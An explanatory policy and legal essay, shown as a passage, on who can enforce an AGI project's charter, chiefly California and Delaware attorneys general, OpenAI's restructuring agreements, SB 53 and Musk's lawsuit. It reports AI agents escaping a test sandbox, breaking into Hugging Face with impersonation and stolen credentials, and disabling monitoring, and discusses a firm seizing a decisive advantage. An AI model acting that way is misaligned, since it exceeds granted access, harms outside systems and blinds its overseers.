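# Outside guardians with the legal power to enforce an AGI project's charter

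## What an outside guardian needs in order to enforce a charter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a common name for AI systems that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Several companies are trying to build it, and two of the best known, OpenAI and Anthropic, have stated in writing what the work is for and have accepted some limits on how they do it. An AGI project's charter is the founding document, or set of documents, that states the project's purpose and limits. It can be a certificate of incorporation, a trust agreement, a settlement with a government or a page of principles on a website, and these differ greatly in legal force.

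A charter is easy to keep while safety and commercial success require the same decisions. It is harder to keep when they conflict, for example when a rival seems a few months ahead and the people who would have to enforce the charter stand to gain from breaking it. Someone else then has to enforce it. A guardian is a person or body outside the project's management that has a recognised right to do so.

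### Why the signatories are not enough

If a couple who own a wood sign a promise never to fell it, they can tear it up when a timber merchant makes a good offer. Many American landowners make the same promise enforceable by granting a conservation easement to a land trust. The trust gets none of the timber money, and it can sue the owners, or whoever buys the wood from them, if the trees are cut down.

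If only the signatories can enforce a charter, they can agree to amend it or overlook a breach. The intended beneficiary is often "humanity", which cannot go to court to enforce it. For example, on November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say who would check that labs comply, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

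Such promises still have some value. Staff and customers remember them, and companies sometimes act cautiously even when it puts them at a disadvantage. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). But a company's managers decide both when to pause and when to resume.

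A chief executive's own safety team has a similar weakness, because the chief executive hires its members, sets its budget and can close it. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard from October 2026, lists four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. A company can have ordinary reasons for reorganising, and some of the work may have moved elsewhere, but none of those teams had a right to continue existing. An outside guardian has a right that management cannot cancel, but it usually knows much less about what is going on than a safety team, whose members work beside the people who train the models.

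A guardian can be more or less outside the company it oversees. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, is a legally separate body, but by the scorecard's count nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

### Nonprofits, trusts and public benefit corporations

Much of what a guardian can do depends on the legal form of the project.

A nonprofit has no owners. It may earn money, but it cannot pay out profits, and it must spend what it has on the purpose in its founding documents. There are no shareholders to complain if the directors depart from that purpose, so American states give that job to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the state's negotiations as seeking concessions to ensure that "charitable assets are used for their intended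 purpose" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

In a trust, trustees hold and manage property for beneficiaries, who can normally sue if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust serves a purpose instead of named beneficiaries, so its founders have to give someone else the right to enforce it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a majority of the company's board.

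A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI's business became a PBC in 2025, and Anthropic is one too. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* explains that the board decides how much weight each interest gets. When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), it noted that only stockholders have the right to elect, remove or sue directors. The public therefore has no way to hold a PBC's directors to account, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for adding the trust.

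### The four requirements

The land trust in the example needs the right to go to court, a way to find out when trees are cut down, a remedy that imposes a serious loss on the violator, and the willingness to use it before all the trees are gone. A guardian of an AGI charter needs the same four things, and the others can be useless if any one is missing.

The right to act often takes the form of standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. Most people a breach would harm do not have standing. A member of the public who thinks OpenAI has strayed from its mission can do little more than write to the attorney general. Some guardians have powers they can use without going to court, such as replacing directors or blocking a model's release, and these are usually quicker.

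Information is harder to get in AI than in forestry, where an inspector can visit once a year and count stumps. A breach of an AGI charter may be a training run, an unpublished test result, or a decision made in a meeting. Companies do not always know the facts themselves. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and advocates that tracks OpenAI's restructuring. A guardian that relies on the company's reports will find out even later.

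Leverage is a guardian's ability to penalize the project, or withhold something it needs, if it breaks the charter. A guardian might penalize the project through fines or lawsuits, or withhold votes, permits, money or computer chips. Leverage depends on the project's needs as much as on the guardian's powers, so a guardian can lose it without any change in the law. For example, a donor has a lot of leverage over a laboratory that depends on donations, but almost none once the laboratory has its own revenue.

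An outside guardian also needs the will and the staff to act in time. Guardians have careers, budgets and other interests. Bonta's statement on OpenAI listed the company's commitment to stay in California alongside safety, and a state that wants to keep a large employer has some reason to be lenient with it. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, apart from part-time directors. The time available may be short. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, but the case did not reach trial until the spring of 2026. In August 2026 Altman told an interviewer that he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of the year, an internal system he would call AGI.

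All four requirements get harder to meet as the project pulls ahead. A capability gap is a large lead of the project's AI systems over those available to everyone else, including the guardian. A guardian facing such a gap may have every document it asked for and not understand them, or the project's systems may work out its next legal move before it does. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could overcome all opposition, including governments. People in the industry discuss this possibility openly. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman told employees in autumn 2026 about three proposals for developing AI safely, and in one scenario a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which rivals train and run their models.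 A guardian could not enforce a court order against such a firm.

### When a breach does not pay

A simple condition ties most of this together. It borrows its logic from the economics of crime, where Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders weigh what they gain against the punishment and the odds of getting it. Let *G* be the project's gain from breaking the charter. Let *d* be the chance that the guardian detects the breach in time, *e* the chance that it then succeeds in enforcing the charter, and *L* the loss the project suffers if it does. If the guardian takes back some of the gain, that counts towards *L*. The project expects to gain *G* and to lose *d* × *e* × *L*, so a project that calculates in this way will keep to the charter when

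*d* × *e* × *L* > *G*.

Because the terms on the left are multiplied, strength in one cannot make up for the absence of another. An attorney general with the power to dissolve a company deters nothing if there is no chance of detecting a breach (*d* = 0). Since neither *d* nor *e* can be greater than 1, *L* has to exceed *G* even for a guardian that detects every breach and wins every case. Halving the chance of detection doubles the loss the guardian must be able to threaten. This is a problem for AGI because the gain from building it first may be larger than any fine a company could pay.

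Information mostly determines *d*, while the guardian's right and will to act affect *e*. Leverage sets *L* and also raises *e*, because a project that needs something from its guardian is less likely to fight. As the capability gap grows, *d* and *e* tend to fall while *G* rises. If the project gains a decisive strategic advantage, the guardian can impose only as much *L* as the project chooses to accept.

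The condition is a rough tool, and its biggest omission is a project that does not weigh gains against losses. Founders who believe they are saving the world may accept any penalty. Other breaches happen without anyone deciding to commit them. In Not For Private Gain's account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff saw warning signs, patched a server and resumed testing, and nobody appears to have weighed a gain against a loss. Threats do little to prevent carelessness, so a guardian that wants to prevent it must be able to inspect the project's work and stop it beforehand.

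*G* and *L* may also fall on different people, as when an executive gets the credit for a fast release and the shareholders pay the fine. Deterrence depends on the project's own estimates of *d* and *e*, which may be far too low. A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt the guardian nearly as much as the project. Some breaches also do harm that no later penalty can repair, just as paying damages to a land trust does not bring back an old wood.

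### A test case: OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

A clause in OpenAI's 2018 Charter shows these difficulties more clearly than a general statement would, and the test for each guardian is whether it could make OpenAI keep that clause. OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI said it would work out the specifics in "case-by-case agreements", and it suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

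The Charter's promise to assist a rival project is hard to enforce because both the trigger and the duty are vague. The Charter doesn't specify which projects count as value-aligned or who estimates their chance of success, and it gives the two-year figure only as what a typical condition "might be". It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves room to argue over "most". Assisting a rival could mean lending it safety researchers, or handing over chips and models.

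To know whether a rival will get to AGI "before we do", a guardian would also have to compare the two companies' unreleased work, which both keep secret. OpenAI cannot see all of the rival's work either, so it has an honest reason for doubt. And a company that believes it is in the lead will never think the clause applies. Altman's forecast of AGI inside OpenAI by the end of 2026 suggests that OpenAI sees itself in roughly that position.

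OpenAI would break the promise by omission, by carrying on with business as usual, so a guardian would have no visible damage to document and no obvious date on which it should have acted.

The drafters probably could not have made the promise at all without some vagueness. Nobody in 2018 could have picked the right benchmark, and agreements between rivals not to compete are suspect under competition law.

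Not For Private Gain confirmed in September 2026 that the Charter, including its stop-and-assist commitment, was still on OpenAI's website. The commitment now also has some legal backing. Clause 4 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), one of the October 2025 restructuring agreements, provides that the new PBC will publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out a similar condition. How much this adds depends on whether the PBC must act on the principles or only publish them. Not For Private Gain reads the agreements as requiring the PBC to adopt the Charter, yet its compliance scoring marked this item as met because the page was still up, which is easier to check than whether OpenAI would stop competing.

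OpenAI's recent statements suggest that the company now gives the promise less weight. Its earlier strategy paper, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, cited the clause and a cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The restructuring removed the cap. In April, Altman (2026) set out five principles in *Our principles* and did not mention stopping or assisting. In the nearest passage, he expects periods of collaboration with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further, which falls well short of ceasing to compete. In OpenAI's November proposal on shared limits, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman praised commercial competition because it "helps prevent a concentration of power".

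None of this withdraws the clause. Altman also promised in April to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, and the company has announced no change to the clause. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on the mission to confirm that it is still committed to it and to describe what it has done to prepare.

### The candidates

Attorneys general and treaty states have very different powers, which come from different sources. The source of a power determines who can take it away.

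| Candidate guardian | Case | Source of its authority |
|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | California and Delaware, over OpenAI | State law on charities and corporations, plus the restructuring agreements |
| Donors | Elon Musk, against OpenAI | The terms of the gift, if a court finds that they bind the recipient |
| Nonprofit boards | The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee | Nonprofit law, the founding documents, and special shares and contract rights in the PBC |
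| Trustees | Anthropic's LTBT | The trust agreement and the special shares that the trust holds |
| Shareholders of a PBC | Investors in a Delaware PBC | Delaware's corporation statute |
| Constitutional courts | Courts that rule against their own governments | The constitution, and the readiness of officials to obey |
| States that are parties to a treaty | Governments that hold one another to an agreement | The treaty, to which each state has consented |

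## The California and Delaware attorneys general and OpenAI

State attorneys general have the oldest claim to enforce a charity's purpose. If someone leaves money to feed a city's hungry, the hungry can hardly enforce the gift themselves, since none of them has a right to any particular meal and few could pay a lawyer. English law therefore let the Crown's attorney general sue trustees who misused a charitable gift, and the American states kept the arrangement. A state attorney general can investigate a charity, sue its directors, ask a court to remove them and object when the charity gives up its assets, but nobody can force the attorney general to do so.

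The California attorney general's power rests on the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. The California Attorney General's Office (2025), in its agreement with OpenAI, summarised the Act as giving the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, holding charities to their founding documents and protecting their assets. The "public benefit corporations" in the Act are nonprofits, unlike the for-profit PBC that runs OpenAI's business. The Act covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, so it applies to the OpenAI Foundation, which is a Delaware corporation. The attorney general can demand a charity's records and question its officers before suing. The attorney general can also authorise a private person to sue in the state's name, and most outsiders have no standing without that permission.

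Delaware has authority because OpenAI incorporated there in 2015. Its attorney general, whom the state's voters elect, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits in court, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The attorney general can also ask the state's Court of Chancery to end a corporation's legal existence for abuse of its powers. A court would be unlikely to take such a drastic step against a working company, so the threat probably deters less than its severity suggests.

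### The Hershey sale of 2002

Attorneys general are most effective when a charity wants to sell something. The chocolate maker Milton Hershey gave control of his company to a trust that runs a school for poor children in Hershey, Pennsylvania. In July 2002, news broke that the trustees, who held more than half of the school's money in company shares, were looking for a buyer. Residents feared for the town's factory. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, went to the local court that supervises trusts, and in early September a judge temporarily barred any sale. About eight weeks after the news broke, the trustees turned down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum company Wrigley.

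Newspapers had reported the plan, so Fisher did not have to discover the breach. The sale required the trustees' signatures, and the judge could freeze it for a few weeks with little harm to the school.

Critics thought Fisher had protected the wrong people. The trust existed for the schoolchildren, and a more diversified fund would have been safer for them. Fisher's office had earlier encouraged the trustees to diversify, but by the summer of 2002 he was running for governor. In the *Columbia Law Review* in 2008, the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff used movements in Hershey's share price to estimate that stopping the sale cost the trust roughly $850 million. Fisher's supporters could answer that Milton Hershey had built the town as well as the school. Pennsylvania's legislature sided with them that autumn and told trustees in such cases to consider the effect on the community.

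The same thing could happen with an AGI project. Its charter may name humanity as the beneficiary, but the attorney general who enforces it answers to the voters of one state, who have their own views about jobs and prices.

### How the attorneys general got their agreements

OpenAI's restructuring was also a transaction that needed to close. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025 after discussions with both attorneys general and with nonprofit groups, according to an Associated Press story carried by SHOOTonline. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to examine the deal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says his office conducted its own investigation for about a year and a half.

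Those reviews were slow, but delay hurt OpenAI more than it hurt the states. The Japanese investor SoftBank had agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion and could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. An attorney general could have cost OpenAI up to $20 billion in funding by continuing to ask questions. Bonta and Jennings used that leverage to win commitments, and at the end of October 2025 each agreed not to object to the restructuring.

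They could use it only once. Investors have since put money into the new structure, and a court would be reluctant to take it apart. The attorneys general now have their ordinary powers over charities plus whatever OpenAI promised in the agreements. California's has numbered clauses, and the most important ones for enforcing the charter are these:

| Clause | What OpenAI agreed to | What it gives the attorney general |
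|---|---|---|
| 4 | The PBC publishes the OpenAI Charter | A public text to quote |
| 8 | On safety and security, the PBC's directors consider only the mission | A legal standard, but no view of the directors' discussions |
| 9–11 | The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets an effective approval right over safety-related actions and can halt releases | Information about the committee's powers; the leverage is the committee's |
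| 18 | Directors of the nonprofit are available to meet every six months, and senior PBC staff every quarter | Information |
| 19 | The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before consenting to certain changes | Information, and time to go to court |
| 20 | The nonprofit pays for outside experts to help review those changes | Information |
| 24 | San Francisco Superior Court decides disputes | Leverage, in the form of a court whose authority OpenAI has accepted |

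### What the clauses are worth

Directors of a Delaware PBC normally have to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and the stated public benefit. Under Clause 8, OpenAI's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests at all on safety and security issues. But no clause defines a safety issue. Bringing a release forward by a month to beat a rival involves both revenue and safety, and directors who treat it as a commercial matter can weigh shareholders' returns again. To prove it was also a safety matter, an attorney general would need to know what they discussed.

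The greatest power in the agreement belongs to the SSC, the safety committee of the nonprofit's board. Under clause 11, the SSC can require safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Clause 9 backs this with a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC, and OpenAI must give the attorney general a copy. Clause 10 keeps the committee's chair off the PBC's board but lets the chair attend its meetings and see its safety papers. If the committee does nothing, the attorney general cannot use the committee's powers himself. He would have to argue in court that the committee members had breached their duties to the mission, and judges usually give directors considerable leeway.

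The meetings in clause 18 are the attorney general's only regular source of inside information. OpenAI promised "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission", a phrase broad enough to cover almost anything. But the clause doesn't list any documents or set a deadline for reporting an accident. Because the meetings are quarterly, the next one scheduled after an accident may be three months away.

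Clause 19 requires the nonprofit to give notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a reduction in the nonprofit's special voting rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Under Clause 20, a notice that leaves out required information does not count and does not start the 21 days, so the nonprofit cannot easily hide the important parts. The attorney general still has no veto and, like Fisher in Pennsylvania, would have to persuade a judge to stop the change.

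An AGI project could break its charter in many ways without making any change on that list. Clause 19 would not require notice if the project started a dangerous training run, relaxed a safety rule, or signed a contract in which its executives had a personal interest. The *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the agreement, when Altman, Brockman and the board member Adam D'Angelo all held personal stakes in Cerebras.

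Clause 20 has the same limit. It requires the nonprofit to reimburse the attorney general for specialists who help him review a merger or a change of mission, but not for computer scientists who could work out why an AI agent had escaped from a test.

None of the clauses sets a penalty. An attorney general who thinks OpenAI has broken the agreement has to prove it under clause 24 and ask the judge for an order. He might also try to reopen the whole deal, since his promise not to object depended on OpenAI having left out no material facts (clause 22), and he reserved all his rights (clause 28). The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups urged Bonta to revisit the deal because of evidence from the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Bonta sued OpenAI six months later over a different matter.

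OpenAI seems to comply most reliably where the agreement sets a date and a number. Clause 14 gave the nonprofit a year to have at least one more director who does not also sit on the PBC's board. OpenAI met the deadline with about six weeks to spare by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The critics' scorecard correctly called this the bare minimum, but anyone could verify compliance by counting directors.

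### Whether clause 4 makes OpenAI stop and assist

If a rival with a good safety record looked likely to reach AGI within two years and OpenAI kept competing, could Bonta use clause 4 to enforce the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing and start assisting?

He could argue that a company that publishes a principle and plainly ignores it is not using it. Clause 4 refers to principles that the PBC "will use", and OpenAI vouched for the accuracy of its statements when it signed. Delaware's summary is stronger because it lists the PBC's use of those principles among the commitments Jennings secured.

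OpenAI would have better answers. Clause 4 requires it to publish a document, and using a document's principles to guide decisions is a looser obligation than carrying out every commitment in it. The clause identifies the Charter by a web address instead of attaching the text, so OpenAI could edit the page and argue that it was still complying. Clause 19 requires 21 days' notice of a change to the PBC's mission, but not of a change to the OpenAI Charter. A judge would also have to decide what the promise's vague terms mean and then specify in an order how one company must help another, and courts are reluctant to issue orders they cannot supervise.

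Clause 4 therefore probably makes the publication of the Charter enforceable, but not the promise to stop and assist. The clause still gives an attorney general good reason to put that promise on the agenda of a quarterly meeting and ask what OpenAI has done to prepare to keep it.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit centres on the July attack on Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had already got out, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also describes other targets, including foreign government databases of health information and OpenAI's own critical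 systems.

Bonta relies on two areas of California law. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how Bonta applies each part. The allegedly fraudulent acts include OpenAI's public statements about safety and its AI agents' use of impersonation and stolen credentials, so Bonta treats deception by an AI agent as deception by the company. The allegedly unfair practice is developing very capable models without matching safeguards.

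Public nuisance, the other basis of the suit, covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Classic examples are a polluted river or a blocked road, but California's cities and counties have applied it more broadly, including against makers of lead paint. That case began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement, and if the case against OpenAI took half as long, it would end in 2036.

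California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state also seeks restitution, the surrender of profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty would depend on how the judge counts violations. Eighty incidents, counted as one violation each by the two defendants, would come to $400,000. Counting misleading statements could produce a far larger total. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson after the trial judge counted each deceptive communication about its pelvic mesh implants separately.

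The court order matters more for safety than the money. A judge could, for example, require better-isolated test environments and punish OpenAI for contempt if it disobeyed. But someone would have to check that OpenAI was complying while its models kept changing.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. He told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The point about other labs has some merit, because a suit against one company does little about a hazard that several share, but it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions.

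Bonta repeated the accusations in a November 22 newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. Unless Bonta asks for an emergency order, the first contested ruling is unlikely before 2027.

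### What the subpoena produced

Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. In the investigation, OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

Bonta's office learned much less about what had happened in the incidents. He alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and instead answered the subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to keep sharing information with the office, so the two sides disagree about how cooperative OpenAI has been. Companies have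 legitimate reasons to resist a broad subpoena, such as protecting trade secrets and details of unrepaired security holes.

If a company doesn't fully comply with a subpoena, the attorney general has to ask a judge to enforce it, which can take months. Filing suit gives Bonta another way to get information, because both sides in a lawsuit can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The suit may be as useful for finding out what happened as for punishing it.

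Even an honest company can report only what it has noticed. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face. Boone reports that Bonta also notes OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The figure of 80 is therefore a minimum. As models get better at avoiding the company's monitors, an attorney general who depends on those monitors will also miss more, however strong his subpoena power.

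### Why Bonta did not sue under charity law

Neither of the laws in the complaint's caption is a charity law or depends on the 2025 agreement, even though Bonta is the main enforcer of the nonprofit's purpose and had signed a detailed contract with it a year earlier.

Part of the reason is probably that the consumer claims are easier to prove. To win under charity law, Bonta would have to show that the nonprofit's directors had betrayed its mission or failed in their duties. That would require examining what they knew, though the failure may have occurred in an engineering team several levels below them. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can point to what the company told the public and what its AI agents did. The restructuring agreement would not have helped much, because no clause specifically requires keeping agents inside a test environment. The closest is the directors' promise to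 consider only the mission, but a sandbox can fail without anyone weighing profit against safety.

The remedies under charity law are also awkward. A court can remove directors or make them repay money they wasted, but taking money from a charity would hurt the cause the attorney general is supposed to protect. The consumer law provides fixed penalties and orders against the business. Bonta may also be saving the charity claims for later, since the agreement preserves his right to bring them.

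The choice suggests that a charter adds less to an attorney general's power than it seems to, at least when something goes wrong in the laboratory. Bonta could have brought much the same case against an AI company that had never been a nonprofit. Other states already treat OpenAI like such a company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how eight attorneys general, from Arizona to West Virginia, announced separate suits on October 14 over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users. After the July attack, fifteen states jointly demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office). These states can act without relying on a charter, which they would have no duty to defend.

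Consumer law might still apply to the OpenAI Charter. If OpenAI privately decided never to honour its promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it, but went on publishing that promise, an attorney general could argue that the Charter misleads the public. OpenAI would answer that a vague statement of principle deceives nobody. If the attorney general won, the remedy would be simpler than forcing OpenAI to help a rival, because the judge could order it to either stand by the promise or take it down, and most companies would take it down.

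### Powers and penalties under SB 53

California also regulates companies like OpenAI through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and took effect the following January. Its heaviest duties fall on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report certain serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and send that office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

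Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Eighty violations at the maximum would cost $80 million, which is 0.4% of OpenAI's contract with Cerebras. A fine of that size would not deter a company that thought breaking the law would help it build AGI first.

The reporting duty is also narrow. As the legislature passed it, SB 53 covers loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many of the 80 incidents may not have qualified. Reports go first to the emergency office, not the attorney general.

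The law's protection for whistleblowers is more promising. A frontier developer may not punish employees who manage safety risks if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This lets the office get information without going through the company's lawyers. An employee who sees a dangerous training run can warn the state while it is still going on, but only if they understand the danger and are willing to risk their career.

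The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that after the July attack, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in favour of adding shutdown controls and independent audits to SB 53. Audits would help an attorney general considerably, because the office would no longer have to rely on the company's own account of its tests.

### Staff, elections and the state's own interests

State charity offices are small. Cindy Lott and colleagues counted about 355 full-time-equivalent staff in such offices across the United States in their 2016 survey *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*. They also handle sham fundraisers, hospital mergers and thousands of late filings. California has one of the larger offices and can move lawyers from its consumer section. States can also pool their efforts, as the eight that sued in October did by sharing outside counsel. Expertise in reading an AI lab's test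 logs is harder to borrow, because most people who have it work for AI companies, which pay far more than a state does.

The attorneys general of both states are elected, and both offices were on the ballot in November 2026, about a year after the agreements. A new California attorney general inherits that state's agreement, because clause 27 lets neither party end it alone. But one who wanted a less confrontational relationship with OpenAI could end it with the company's written consent, or let the quarterly meetings become a formality. Elections can also make an attorney general bolder. Suing a company whose AI has attacked another business is likely to be popular, and Fisher's conduct in Pennsylvania shows how fast an attorney general can move when voters are watching. A slow departure from an abstract mission is much less likely to get the same attention.

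According to the opening recitals of California's agreement with OpenAI, the company provides thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy, with more hiring, offices and tax revenue expected. OpenAI promises in clause 1 to keep its headquarters in California, and under clause 19 it must give the same notice of a plan to leave as of a plan to change its mission. Leaving would not affect humanity's interest in safe AI, so these terms protect California's own interests. OpenAI can also infer from them what the state is afraid of losing. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's executives had discussed moving out of the state if the review went badly, although the company said it had no plans to leave.

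Bonta sued a year later despite this interest. The interest might matter more in a dispute over whether OpenAI should stop building its most valuable product, because enforcing the charter would then reduce jobs and tax revenue in California.

The federal government could also take away some of these powers. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The Federal Communications Commission then began exploring whether it could override such laws itself. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed this (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order cannot repeal state laws, though Congress can override them.

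A federal AI law would most easily displace SB 53, because SB 53 applies only to AI. It would be less likely to displace the Unfair Competition Law, which covers every kind of business, or charity law, which is older than the United States. Congress could still word a ban broadly enough to block suits like Bonta's when they concern how a company trains and tests its models. The attorney general might then keep the right to enforce the nonprofit's purpose but lose the laws that have so far been most useful for finding out what happens inside the laboratory.

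## Elon Musk's suit to enforce OpenAI's founding purpose

When an attorney general declines to enforce a charity's purpose, hardly anyone else can. A neighbour who thinks the local animal shelter neglects its dogs can complain to the state but cannot sue the shelter. Judges have kept this rule partly because a charity that anyone could sue might spend its donations on lawyers. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who gave it about $38 million, relied on exceptions to the rule when he sued the company in 2024.

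### Who can sue besides the attorney general

Under one exception, a private person can sue in the state's name as a "relator", but only with the attorney general's permission. This helps when the attorney general wants to act and lacks the staff, but it is no use when the attorney general would prefer to leave the charity alone.

A charity's own directors can sue without the attorney general's permission, at least in California. In 1961 the trustees of an osteopathic college in Los Angeles voted for changes that would turn it into an ordinary medical school, and three of the 26 trustees sued to block the changes. The attorney general declined to sue. He told the court he had no information on whether the majority were diverting the college's assets, but he had concluded that the changes would not harm the public.

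California's Supreme Court let the three trustees go ahead with their suit. Traynor (1964), writing for the majority in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, explained that an attorney general may never hear of a charity's wrongdoing, or may not know the charity well enough to see why it matters. He added that the attorney general had applied the wrong test, because a charity must use its assets for the purposes it received them for, even if another use would also serve the public. An attorney general who excused OpenAI because its growth was good for Californians would make the same mistake.

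One justice dissented, arguing that the legislature had given the job to the attorney general alone. The college never went back to osteopathy, and it is now the medical school of the University of California, Irvine.

Directors have to sue while they still hold their seats. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman in November 2023, lost their seats when he returned a few days later, so they would have had to file within those few days. California's Supreme Court held in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) that a director who loses the seat after suing can continue the case.

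Because a gift belongs to whoever receives it, donors traditionally had no right to sue unless they had reserved an interest, such as a right to take the money back. Courts have since let more donors sue. In 2005 a California appeals court let a foundation sue over a surgery professorship it had endowed at UCLA. The gift's terms sent the money to another medical school if UCLA did not meet them. The *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of the law that American judges often follow, ruled out suits by donors in its 1959 version but allowed them in the 2012 one.

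Anyone else needs a special interest to sue, meaning a stake in the charity that the general public does not share. That is hard to show when the charity's beneficiary is humanity.

### From the complaint to the trial

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and withdrew the case that June. On August 5 he sued again in federal court, alleging that Altman and Greg Brockman had won his donations by promising a nonprofit that would share its technology, and had then used it to build a business with Microsoft. By November the complaint had grown to 26 claims, with Musk's AI company, xAI, as a co-plaintiff. It also named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a defendant, because he had not answered Musk's requests to join as a plaintiff. Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from the case, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI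 US lawsuit* (2025).

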